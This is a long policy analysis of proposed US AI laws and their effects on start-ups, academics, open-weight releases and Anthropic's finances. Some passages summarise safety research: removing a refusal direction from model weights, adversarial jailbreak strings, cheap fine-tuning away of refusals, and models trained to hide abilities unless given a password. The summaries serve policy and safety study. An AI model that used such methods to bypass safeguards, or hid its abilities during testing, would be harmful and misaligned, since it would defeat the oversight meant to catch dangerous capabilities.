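The permanent ban on superintelligence has no exemption for small developers. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, from Senator Sanders's office, applies the penalties to "any person or entity". This clause alone would give a small developer little reason to worry, because no company of ten people is close to building a system that outperforms humans at most things.

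The precursor ban is much more likely to catch small developers. It applies to any "person", and Reason mentions no exemption for small companies. A start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model to find flaws in its customers' software needs a model that can hack, which is one of the listed traits. The start-up would be in the same legal position as OpenAI but would have far fewer lawyers.

The recklessness standard would give some protection to a founder who had no idea that a model could hack, but very little to a security company that advertises that its model can.

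Most AI start-ups don't train large models. They pay a frontier developer for access to its model and build a product on it, such as a tool for drafting contracts. If the frontier model has a listed trait, a start-up that uses it in a product may be deploying an unlawful system, and would also lose its supplier.

The ban on funding would probably fall harder on start-ups than on established companies. Google can pay for research out of its advertising profits, but a start-up needs investors. Before investing, they would want to know whether the start-up's future models could show a listed trait, which nobody can know for certain until training is finished. OpenAI and Anthropic also depend on investors, so in this respect the bill would favour the old technology giants over newer companies of every size.

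The pause covers only models trained with at least 10^25 operations, which cost about $21 million at the computing rental price used earlier. Small developers that train from scratch are therefore exempt. Those that fine-tune are exempt only if the law counts their own computing and excludes the original training.

Charters follow the same line, except that small companies that don't train models might also need them. Stan says any company that "builds or sells" advanced AI would need a charter. A three-person company whose contract-drafting tool runs on another developer's frontier model arguably sells advanced AI. If the department read "sells" that way, thousands of small companies would need federal charters. Congress could avoid this by copying the ARCH model bill's exemption for resellers and for businesses that build a model into their products.

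The Regulatory Flexibility Act of 1980 would give small developers some help. It usually requires federal agencies to study how a new rule would affect small businesses and to consider cheaper alternatives. Unless Congress said otherwise, the act would apply to the new department's charter rules, but not to the bans, because Congress would have written those.

The 10^25 threshold could also change. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that the department's secretary would have total authority to define "advanced" AI and could adjust the threshold as the technology develops. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, writing about SB 1047, argues that a fixed threshold would be bad for small developers because it would come to cover start-ups and hobbyists as chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations.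 The commenter compares it with American financial surveillance, where the reporting threshold has been $10,000 since 1970 and would be about $80,000 if it had kept up with inflation.

If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, which is close to the recent trend, the $21 million run will cost about $1.3 million in ten years. The secretary would have to raise the threshold roughly sixteenfold by then to keep small companies below it.

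But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, since a training run of a given size will produce a more dangerous model each year. Under the bill, a secretary appointed by the president makes this choice, and would lower the threshold if concerned mainly about superintelligence or raise it if concerned mainly about start-ups.

### Charters as a barrier to entry

A charter would bring expenses beyond paperwork. According to Wilkins, companies would have to give the secretary complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure, including data centres. A frontier developer already has a security department that could host inspectors. A start-up that rents its computing has no data centre of its own, so its cloud provider would have to agree to give access and might decide that a small customer was not worth the trouble.

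Delay may cost a new company more than any of this. Suppose a start-up has $20 million in the bank and spends $2 million a month. If the department takes six months to decide on a charter, the start-up spends $12 million, more than half its money, before it can lawfully begin its work. An established company can cover its expenses with sales of its existing models while it waits, as long as those are still legal.

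The penalties would also fall harder on small developers. According to Wilkins, the bill would allow individuals to be banned from working in the industry for ten years, in addition to the prison terms. A start-up that lost its founder this way would probably close, whereas a large developer that lost an engineering director would promote someone else.

A licence can protect the companies that already have one, as happened in American trucking. From 1935 a trucking company needed a federal certificate to carry goods between states. Companies already in business got one almost automatically and could object when a newcomer applied. Congress loosened the rules in 1980, and the number of licensed carriers roughly doubled within a decade. The AI department could avoid the worst of this by making current developers apply on the same terms as everyone else and giving rivals no right to object.

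Banking is a closer comparison, since banks also need charters. More than 100 new banks opened in the United States in a typical year before the 2008 financial crisis, and almost none in the years after it. Bankers blamed the new regulations, but Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich of the Federal Reserve, who modelled banks' decisions to enter the market from 1976 to 2013, concluded that at least 75% of the fall would have happened without any change in regulation, because interest rates were low and the economy was weak. The number of banks that opened before the crisis also shows that a charter requirement does not necessarily stop new companies from entering, although a bank costs far less to start than a frontier developer.

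Computing costs are already a much higher barrier for AI developers than compliance costs. Any developer that needs a charter to train a model will spend at least $21 million on a single run. If compliance costs $2 million, that adds about 10%. The increase would put off some developers, but most of those that can't afford $23 million couldn't have afforded $21 million either.

### Influence over the rules

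Large companies have more influence over a regulator because they can employ people full-time to deal with it. Roll Call reports that the bill would also set up a board of AI experts to advise the department, and many of the people who best understand frontier models work or have worked for frontier developers. To limit the large companies' influence, Congress could bar board members from holding shares in AI companies and reserve some seats for people from small ones.

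Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave critics their best evidence in May 2023, when he asked the Senate for a new agency to license models above a certain level of ability. Andreessen's essay appeared three weeks later. (Altman also said that the rules should not burden smaller companies and open-source developers, which fits badly with a plot against them.)

The large companies' later actions suggest that they don't expect to profit from strict rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic eventually decided that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported it. OpenAI and Anthropic later backed the milder Illinois audit law. The simplest explanation is that large developers will accept rules that cost them little and fight those that might stop a product, regardless of the effect on smaller rivals. The Sanders-Casar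 bill is one that might stop a product.

### Who gains from a freeze

A pause could still help the leaders financially. Frontier developers spend enormous sums training each new generation of models because their rivals do the same. If the law stopped all of them at once, each could keep selling its current model and save the cost of training the next. Something similar happened to American cigarette companies in 1971, when Congress banned their advertisements from television and radio. They spent less on advertising and their profits rose, since much of the advertising had only moved customers from one company to another. The ban also made it harder for new brands to become known.

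Supporters of a pause can answer that it would hold back the leaders and let everyone else catch up. A company below the threshold could keep training larger models until it reached 10^25 operations, while a company above it could not make its next model any larger. At the rate of algorithmic progress estimated earlier, a run just under the threshold could match today's 10^26-operation models in about 27 months. A six-month pause would leave most of the leaders' advantage intact, but a three-year pause could eliminate it, at least for leaders whose models are no larger than 10^26 operations.

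The leaders could also train models just under the threshold, though, and they have more chips for experiments and unpublished methods that their rivals lack. The companies best placed to catch up would be those that can spend $10 million or $20 million on a training run, not start-ups with ten employees. A small developer of a specialised product, such as software that reads X-rays, might gain from a halt in the progress of general-purpose models, because it would have less reason to fear that next year's chatbot would replace it.

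This assumes that the leading models stay on sale. If courts read the precursor ban as Reason does, the largest developers would immediately lose their main products, and savings on training could not make up for the loss.

### How SB 1047 treated small developers

The burden on developers depends largely on how a bill is drafted, as California's SB 1047 shows. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan, be able to shut a model down and, later, pay for yearly audits. Its final version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

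The $100 million threshold was meant to protect small companies. A run of 10^26 operations costs about $210 million at today's rental prices, so the operations test would currently decide which models the bill covered. If the cost of such a run fell below $100 million, the money test would decide instead, and runs below that threshold would stay exempt however far prices dropped. This answers the objection in the Astral Codex Ten comment. But a developer with very efficient methods could build something dangerous for $50 million and also remain exempt.

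Fine-tuning needed a rule of its own. Early drafts left it unclear how much someone could change a model before becoming responsible for it. Under the final version, a company that modified a covered model took on a developer's duties only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. At $3 per chip-hour, that much computing costs:

(3 × 10^25) ÷ (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 21 million chip-hours, or about $62 million

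Almost no start-up fine-tunes on that scale. Below the threshold, the duties stayed with the company that had built the original model.

The maximum fine for a first violation also rose with the developer's budget, because it was set at 10% of the cost of the computing used for the model. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the U.S. Senate has a flat minimum fine of $1 million a day. One day's fine at that rate is 2% of annual revenue for a company taking in $50 million a year and 0.002% for one taking in $50 billion.

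By the time SB 1047 passed in August 2024, it placed no direct duties on small developers, but much of the campaign against it continued as if it did. Opponents had a better argument that the bill could hurt small companies indirectly, because a large developer worried about its legal duties might stop releasing models that those companies build on.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September for nearly the opposite reason. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and said that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. Any exemption for small developers is open to this criticism, because a model's danger does not depend on its owner's revenue.

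### Revenue lines and tiers

California's next law, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, divides companies by revenue. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents. Only a "large frontier developer", with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must also publish a detailed safety framework and follow it. The fines, up to $1 million per violation, apply only to large frontier developers. The law also counts the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large company can't avoid the stricter rules by putting its AI work in a small subsidiary.

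The version of New York's RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have imposed duties on companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before she signed it, and the law now uses the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

New York's change from a spending test to a revenue test matters for well-funded companies with little revenue. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised money in April 2025 at a valuation of $32 billion, with no product on the market. A company like that could spend a billion dollars on training and still count as small under a revenue test, even though its stated goal is superintelligence. The spending test would have covered it. A legislature could apply the full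 duties to any company that met either test.

Each kind of line puts a limit on how heavy a fixed cost can be for the smallest company it covers. For a cost of $2 million a year:

| Where the line falls | Smallest company covered | Cost at that size |
|---|---|---|
| No floor (precursor ban) | any | no limit |
| 10^25 operations (pause and charters) | spends about $21 million on a training run | 10% of the run |
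| 10^26 operations and $100 million (SB 1047) | spends about $210 million on a run, and never less than $100 million | 1% of the run, and never more than 2% |
| $500 million in revenue (full duties in SB 53 and the RAISE Act) | takes in $500 million a year | 0.4% of revenue |

The 10% will rise as computing gets cheaper, unless the secretary raises the threshold. The limits for the state laws will hold regardless of chip prices.

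A third approach is to sort systems by risk. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington campaign group, published a model bill called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, with four tiers that ran from "low-concern" to "extremely high-concern". Developers in the lowest tier, including nearly every small company, would have had no significant duties, while those in higher tiers would have needed federal permits. Makers of specialised tools, such as self-driving cars and fraud detectors, could have used a short form to get a quick exemption. The licensing scheme was as ambitious as the Sanders-Casar charters, but it would have cost most start-ups almost nothing. A developer whose model was near the boundary between two tiers would still have had to pay somebody to work out which one applied.

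### The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts

Two of the latest bills in Congress are closer to these approaches than to a ban. Transformer reported in December 2026 that Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. Neither bill would override stronger state laws, so a large company would also have to comply with California's and New York's rules, while a company below the revenue thresholds would avoid most of the state duties.

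The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. A start-up waiting for approval would use up its savings, as it would while waiting for a charter, but it could train the model first and at least have something to show investors. Schiff could reduce the damage by setting a deadline for decisions and basing fees on company size. The Food and Drug Administration charged more than $4 million in 2025 to review a typical new drug, but it can waive the fee for the first application from a company with fewer than 500 employees.

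The FRONTIER Act might not be the cheaper of the two for a small developer, even though it sets no binding federal safety standards. If the government can block a model without having published a standard for it to meet, a developer has to guess what officials will accept, and large companies can hire former officials to help.

### The burden clause by clause

The table shows who would pay more relative to their size under each part of the Sanders-Casar bill, and which change would help small developers most.

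| Clause | Heavier burden | Most useful change |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Large developers, the only ones near it | None needed |
| Precursor ban: products lost | Large developers, and start-ups that build on their models | Measurable thresholds for each trait |
| Precursor ban: testing and legal advice | Small developers | Free government testing |
| Ban on funding | Start-ups and the newer frontier developers | Protection for investors who checked first |
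| Pause | Large developers | Count only the computing a fine-tuner adds |
| Charters | The smallest companies above the threshold, and resellers if they need one | Exempt resellers, set deadlines and scale fees |
| Prison, industry bans and dissolution | Small developers, if they break the law at all | Warnings for first offences that did no harm |

Exempting small developers from the precursor ban would be the wrong way to help them. A system too dangerous for OpenAI to possess is no safer at a five-person company, which probably has worse security. No country exempts small chemical companies from a ban on making nerve gas. A size exemption would also encourage large companies to move forbidden work into small ones.

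Free testing would directly reduce the fixed cost. Checking whether a model can hack or help people build weapons takes specialists a start-up can't afford, but a government laboratory could run the same tests for hundreds of companies. If a company that passed could rely on the result in court, it would no longer need to pay for the legal certainty that large developers get from their own staff.

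## Open-weight models, academic research and experimentation

Academics, students and hobbyists usually have even less money than start-ups, so they depend on models that others have trained and released. Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University surveyed 50 academic AI researchers in 2024 and found that most could use between one and eight chips at a time, for days or weeks. Eight H100s would take about a year to perform 10^23 operations, a hundredth of the Sanders-Casar threshold.

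Modifying a released model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. In 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues showed that a model with 33 billion parameters could be fine-tuned on a single consumer graphics card in under 12 hours.

Much of this work is hard to do with rented access to a closed model. Customers generally see only the model's answers, whereas researchers who have the weights can observe and change the model's internal activity as it runs. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight models and found in each a single pattern of internal activity that made the model refuse harmful requests. When they erased the pattern, the model mostly stopped refusing. This showed how shallow the models' safety training was, but it also gave anyone with the weights a quick way to undo that training.

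Work on open models can expose faults in closed ones too. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to calculate strings of apparent gibberish that made the models answer questions they would normally refuse. The method required access to the weights, but some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other closed products.

### What counts as possessing a model

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban possessing a system with a listed trait, according to Reason. This is the part of the bill that matters most to people who download models. American courts usually treat people as possessing something if they have custody of it, or if they have the power and the intention to control it while it is somewhere else. A student with a model on a laptop has custody of it, and a professor who loads one onto a rented server has control. Someone who uses ChatGPT probably has neither, since OpenAI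 can change or withdraw the model at any time. The ban would therefore push researchers from open weights towards the large companies' online services, if those stayed legal.

Courts have also been reluctant to punish people for files they didn't know they had. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to increase a man's sentence for illegal images that his browser had saved automatically, because nobody had shown that he knew about them. A student could, however, know that they have a model file without knowing what the model can do. One who had read the developer's report on the model's hacking ability would therefore have a weaker defence to a charge of recklessness than one who hadn't.

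People would also still have copies they downloaded before a ban. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 let owners keep the guns they already had, while a 2018 rule on bump stocks, which make rifles fire faster, gave owners about 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. Letting people keep old models would be less effective than letting them keep old guns, because anyone with a lawful copy could quickly make many unlawful ones. Giving people a deadline to delete their copies would be fairer than making possession a crime immediately, but the government could hardly check whether anyone had met it.

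### Five cases

The table applies the proposals to five cases. The ban column uses Reason's reading, in which any one of the listed traits makes a system unlawful.

| Case | Precursor ban | Pause, then charters | ARCH model bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student fine-tuning a downloaded model at home | Unlawful if the model has a listed trait; punishable if the student was at least reckless | Allowed, unless the original training counts and reached 10^25 | Not liable |
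| University training a model at 10^23 operations | Probably lawful for a general model, doubtful for one trained on pathogens | Allowed | Not liable |
| Non-profit studying dangerous capabilities | Unlawful if it holds the model itself | Small experiments allowed; further training of the largest models uncertain | Not liable |
| Start-up releasing weights trained above 10^26 | Almost certainly unlawful | New training stops; later needs a charter and approval | Strictly liable for five years |
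| Website hosting other people's weights | At risk, at least once it knows what a file can do | Allowed; may need a charter if it sells access | Not liable |

Under the Future of Life Institute's ARCH model bill, only frontier developers in an AI model's chain of development can be liable. The list of exempt parties doesn't name non-profits, but this rule also protects them from liability.

The list names accredited universities, but this has no effect. A university that has never trained a model above 10^26 operations isn't a frontier developer anyway. One that had, and whose model caused a catastrophe, would not be exempt, because a separate condition requires that an exempt party not itself be a frontier developer in the chain. If the institute wants to protect a future university laboratory working at that scale, it needs to change that condition.

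For the start-up, the ARCH model bill leaves unclear how long liability for released weights would last. A general clause makes frontier developers liable for all catastrophic harm their models cause, with no time limit, but the clause on released weights adds the five-year period. Courts usually prefer a specific clause to a general one, so liability for released weights would probably end after five years, though a victim harmed in the sixth year would certainly argue that the general clause still applies.

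Under the pause, simple arithmetic settles the university's case. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, trained its first OLMo model, with 7 billion parameters, on about 2.5 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2.5 × 10^12) ≈ 1.05 × 10^23

Renting the chips for a run of 10^23 would cost about $210,000, and a university could do a hundred such runs for the computing cost of one at the threshold in Stan's account. (The MIRI draft treaty, with its lower limits, would require approval and monitoring.)

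The student is probably safe from the pause too, even if a regulator counts the original training. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from 2025, fits on a good home graphics card in compressed form. It has about 33 billion parameters and was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10^24 operations. That is close to the threshold, and the next model of its size could cross it. The non-profit has more to worry about because it would want to study the largest models, which are already above 10^25 operations.

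The precursor ban leaves the most for courts to decide. A university's general-purpose model trained with 10^23 operations would be poor at hacking by current standards, but a biology model of the same size might help people make weapons. The Arc Institute, a Californian research non-profit, released the genome model Evo 2 with Stanford and other partners in 2025. The developers took the sensible precaution of excluding viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from its training data. A record of such precautions would help a university show that it had not been reckless.

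A hosting website has custody of the files, and the largest such site, Hugging Face, stores more than two million models, more than it can test. Section 230 would not protect hosts, because the immunity it gives websites doesn't apply to federal crimes. American law on child abuse images offers a workable approach, requiring sites to report what they find but imposing no general duty to search. Congress could likewise require hosts to remove a model once the new department had identified it as unlawful. Without such a rule, a cautious site would probably delete anything that looked risky, including models that safety researchers need.

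### Research that needs a dangerous model

Researchers have to test a safeguard on a system that could do harm to learn whether it works. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide some of their abilities unless the user supplied a password, then checked whether testers without the password could bring those abilities out. A little fine-tuning on good examples was often enough. This finding is useful when a model might underperform in a safety test, but the researchers got it by deliberately building models that conceal what they can do, which is close to the deception trait that Roll Call describes.

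The recklessness standard would not protect the non-profit, since it would know exactly what it had. The ban on funding could also deter the foundations that pay for the work. Neither the September summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office nor the accounts by Reason, Roll Call and Stan mention an exemption for research. The summary does say that the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and learning how to remove them would require experiments on dangerous models.

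The non-profit could instead test a model on its developer's premises to avoid possessing it. That helps only while the developer can lawfully possess the model, and it gives the developer a say in who examines its product.

Even laws on biological and chemical weapons allow research. Federal law punishes with up to ten years in prison anyone who possesses a biological agent of a type or quantity not reasonably justified by "bona fide research" or another peaceful purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a laboratory make up to 100 grams a year of its most restricted chemicals, which include nerve agents, for medical and other research without declaring it. Congress could use the wording of the biological weapons law in an AI bill, and a prosecutor would then have to show that the research was a pretext or the quantity absurd.

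AI has no obvious equivalent of a 100-gram limit, because a laboratory with one copy of a model can make as many more as it likes. An AI exemption would therefore have to limit where the model runs and who can copy it.

### How liability could end open releases

The ARCH model bill would never make students, universities or non-profits pay damages, but they could still lose their supply of models if developers stopped publishing weights. A developer that publishes its weights would remain liable for five years, but it could no longer watch for misuse, block a customer or withdraw the model, as it could if it kept them secret.

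Suppose released weights have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to a $10 billion catastrophe. The expected damages are:

5 years × 0.0001 × $10 billion = $5 million

That is a little over 2% of the cost of renting the chips for a 10^26 run, and wouldn't stop a company that had a good reason to release its model. At a 1 in 100 chance, the expected damages would be $500 million, more than twice the rental cost, and most people would prefer that the company not release the model. In principle, then, strict liability mainly discourages releases that should be discouraged.

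In practice it could discourage others too, because the developer receives so little of the benefit. Companies publish weights to attract engineers, undercut rivals or sell related services, not to help the graduate students who download them. A $5 million expected cost might outweigh these indirect gains, particularly if insurers refused to cover released weights. The company's lawyers would also focus on the $10 billion rather than the expected cost.

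Some of this retreat may happen anyway. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta did more than any other American developer to popularise open weights, wrote in July 2025 that it would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". No law required this caution. If open releases declined after a state passed the ARCH model bill, it would be hard to tell how much the bill had contributed.

Users would keep the models they had already downloaded but lose access to newer ones, so a researcher in 2029 might be testing safeguards on models from 2026 while companies sold much more capable ones. Foreign releases would fill part of the gap. The bill applies to any frontier developer whose model people use in the state, but a court would struggle to collect damages from a Chinese company with no American assets. American developers would therefore be the first to stop publishing weights. Researchers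 would then depend more on Chinese models, and people harmed by those models would have little chance of compensation.

The Sanders-Casar bill forbids possession of prohibited models regardless of where they came from. This makes it more thorough than the ARCH model bill and much harsher on researchers.

### The case against exempting open weights

A closed developer can correct a mistake after release. In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state was using Claude to attack about 30 organisations, and it closed the accounts. With downloaded weights, nobody would have been watching, and there would have been no accounts to close. (The attackers did choose a closed model even though open ones were available, presumably because it was better.)

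People can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Simon Lermen and colleagues removed nearly all refusals from a 70-billion-parameter Meta model in 2023, using one chip and less than $200. The download doesn't include filters that a company runs on its own servers.

A broad exemption for open weights would also invite evasion. A company forbidden to sell a model that can hack could publish it instead, and a foreign customer could then run the model the company was not allowed to run. Even models shared under a narrow exemption for researchers can leak. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights publicly online.

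These are good reasons not to exempt open weights as a class. They are weaker reasons to stop a known laboratory from studying a dangerous model on secure machines, because the public never gets the weights.

### How far behind open models are

The argument that an exemption would defeat the rule depends partly on how soon open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI estimated in November 2024 that the best open-weight models were about a year behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average gap at about three months. That December, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, put it at four to eight months. The best open-weight models are now Chinese and are still some months behind.

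These estimates used different measures, so the gap may have shrunk less than they suggest. Test scores can also overstate the ability of a model whose developer has tuned it to the tests. Still, all of the estimated gaps are short compared with the time it takes to pass a law or staff a department.

Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on one expensive gaming graphics card matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. If hacking ability follows the same pattern, someone could run an equivalent of July's OpenAI agents on a home computer by the middle of 2027, although one card could run only a few of them, not 1,200.

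### How much danger a release adds

The relevant risk for policy is marginal risk, meaning the harm people can do with newly released weights beyond what they could already do with the internet, closed models and older weights. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues found that existing research was mostly insufficient to estimate it. The same year, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring them instead.

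OpenAI tried to measure the danger of its gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. Its researchers trained the larger model to be as good as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. The resulting model was still worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and only slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little danger. It was judging its own product, but outsiders could repeat the test once they had the weights.

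That result is reassuring only about models that trail the leaders. In May 2025 Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make biological or similar weapons. If open-weight models were three to eight months behind in biology as well, they reached the same level between August 2025 and January 2026, without those safeguards.

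Those safeguards have been improving, which widens the difference. The UK institute found ways around the protections of every system it tested in 2025, but its experts needed more than seven hours to get biological answers that one model was meant to withhold, compared with 10 minutes for a model released six months earlier. On an open-weight model, an attacker can simply train the protections away.

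The clearest harm so far is AI-generated child abuse imagery, which is not catastrophic in the ARCH model bill's sense. In 2023 analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, found more than 20,000 AI-generated images posted in one month on a single forum for child abuse material, and judged nearly 3,000 of the images they assessed to be criminal. Offenders were making such images with open image generators, where no company checks each request. Neither the 10^25 threshold nor the precursors that Reason and Roll Call describe are aimed at these generators.

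The evidence suggests that the first release at a new level of dangerous ability adds far more risk than the tenth, so a rule could focus on first releases. But a regulator that compared each model only with the previous one would approve many small increases that added up to a large one. It should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as what a novice can do with a search engine.

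### Licensed access, public computing and staged release

Licensing researchers is the remedy closest to existing practice. More than 200 American laboratories have registered under the Federal Select Agent Program to keep dangerous microbes and toxins. They must secure their stocks and admit inspectors, and the FBI checks everyone with access. A similar licence for AI would suit non-profits and universities, and students could work under their university's licence. Independent researchers would find it harder to get one, and most amateurs would be excluded.

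Under the Sanders-Casar bill, if the precursor ban took effect before the department could issue licences, safety research on banned models would have to stop just when the department needed it to write its rules. Congress would need to grant a temporary exemption, perhaps for laboratories that registered and kept their models offline.

The LLaMA leak is a reason to keep a model's weights in one place and give researchers remote access to them. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded project at Northeastern University in Boston, already does this with large open-weight models. Researchers send their experiments to its machines, where they can inspect and alter a model's internal activity without downloading the model. A government could ask developers of closed models to make them available on the same terms. The developers would worry about theft and want a say in who got access,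 so somebody with no stake in the results should make that decision.

Public computing would make researchers less dependent on companies' releases. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips from the H100's generation. At the H100's speed, they would perform:

5,448 × (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 7.8 × 10^21 operations an hour

The whole machine could therefore do the university's 10^23 run in about 13 hours, but a 10^25 run would take 53 days, during which nobody else could use the machine. Public machines can produce good small models for science but are unlikely to keep researchers supplied with models close to the frontier.

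Under staged release, developers treat the months between closed and open models as a trial period. OpenAI tried a version of this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months and looking for misuse between releases, and reported no strong evidence of it. A modern rule might let a developer publish weights once closed models of similar ability had been in wide use for six months and the weights had passed a worst-case test like OpenAI's. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill already counts open-source release as deployment, and its tests would have to match or exceed real attempts to get around safeguards, according to LegisLetter. For open weights, those tests should include fine-tuning. The weakness of a staged-release rule is that foreign developers would not have to wait.

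Developers can also try to make weights safer before publishing them. In August 2025 researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and the UK AI Security Institute reported that they had filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models were no worse at unrelated tasks, and resisted relearning the material through 300 million tokens of further training on it. They could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt. Filtering would do little about hacking, because the knowledge it requires is hard to separate from that of ordinary programming.

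## Costs to large developers, their customers and the public

A halt would also hurt the largest developers, their investors and customers, and people who might benefit from better AI. The financial costs to a developer are easiest to see at Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts when it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public.

### What a halt would strand

Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the three months to September 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier. It has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. These commitments equal 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing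 payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

Under the Sanders-Casar pause, Anthropic could keep selling its existing models, which bring in far more than they cost to run. In the first half of 2026 it took in $16.3 billion and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. It spent another $9.7 billion on computing for research and future models, according to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026). The pause would stop much of this research and development spending from producing anything.

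For a rough upper estimate, suppose the commitments fall evenly over 20 years, four fifths of the computing is for future models, as in the first half of 2026, and a two-year pause leaves all of that idle:

($895.4 billion ÷ 20) × 2 × 0.8 ≈ $72 billion

Anthropic could survive that. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It could also use many of the idle chips for smaller experiments or for customers. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term rentals because it was so short of computing power, and this was the main reason for its operating loss of $567 million. A pause might have let it cancel some of those rentals and make a profit.

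A longer pause would be more dangerous for developers, because the income from a frozen model would probably shrink. Most of Anthropic's customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Price cuts and discounts already reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. During a pause, cheaper models would keep improving until they reached the computing threshold.

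The precursor ban could ruin Anthropic. If courts agreed with Reason that one listed trait makes a model unlawful, Anthropic would lose its main products and still owe much of the money it has committed to computing. Its cash and credit would cover about 16% of its commitments. The share filing could help a prosecutor, because in it Anthropic warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

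Some of the losses would pass to suppliers and lenders. The chipmaker Broadcom is financing Anthropic's chip rent through $42 billion of notes, which accrue 9% interest instead of requiring it in cash, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If the full amount were outstanding, a two-year pause would add about $8 billion to the debt. Other contracts are easier to leave, such as Anthropic's agreement to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing until May 2029, which either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic would owe about $3.75 billion for the notice period, and SpaceX would have to find another customer for the chips.

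Ordinary savers would bear some of the loss too. In late 2025 Nvidia alone made up about 8% of the S&P 500, the share index that many American pension savings track. Households could also pay for power lines built for data centres that never opened. Ohio's regulators reduced that risk in 2025 by making new large data centres in one utility's area pay for at least 85% of the power they sign up for, whether or not they use it.

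Investors probably couldn't make the government compensate them. When Kansas banned alcohol in the 1880s, Peter Mugler's $10,000 brewery lost at least three quarters of its value, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1887 that the state owed him nothing. Anthropic also warns its new shareholders that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

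### Nineteen days without two models

Customers have already experienced something like a brief ban. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were unavailable until 1 July.

The Pentagon said within days that it would "no longer be single-threaded to one AI provider" (Fortune, 2026). David Linthicum, a cloud-computing analyst, told Fortune he expected the dispute to end within 48 hours, but it went on for another two weeks. He also warned of a "chilling effect" on research, because OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model.

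The withdrawal did no obvious damage to Anthropic's sales. It lasted 19 days, all in the second quarter, when revenue rose by about 144% to $11.6 billion. Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter, but Mowshowitz attributes that mainly to stronger competition and to customers' dislike of some of Anthropic's models. Individual customers may still have had serious trouble that doesn't show up in total revenue, for example if a company's software worked properly only with one of the withdrawn models.

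Customers could get by because Anthropic's older models and all its rivals' products remained available. Under Reason's interpretation of the precursor ban, every leading American model would become unavailable at once, so even a customer with three suppliers might lose access to all three. Congress could soften this by letting existing customers use a banned model for a few months while they moved to something else, although people who think those models are dangerous would object to leaving them running.

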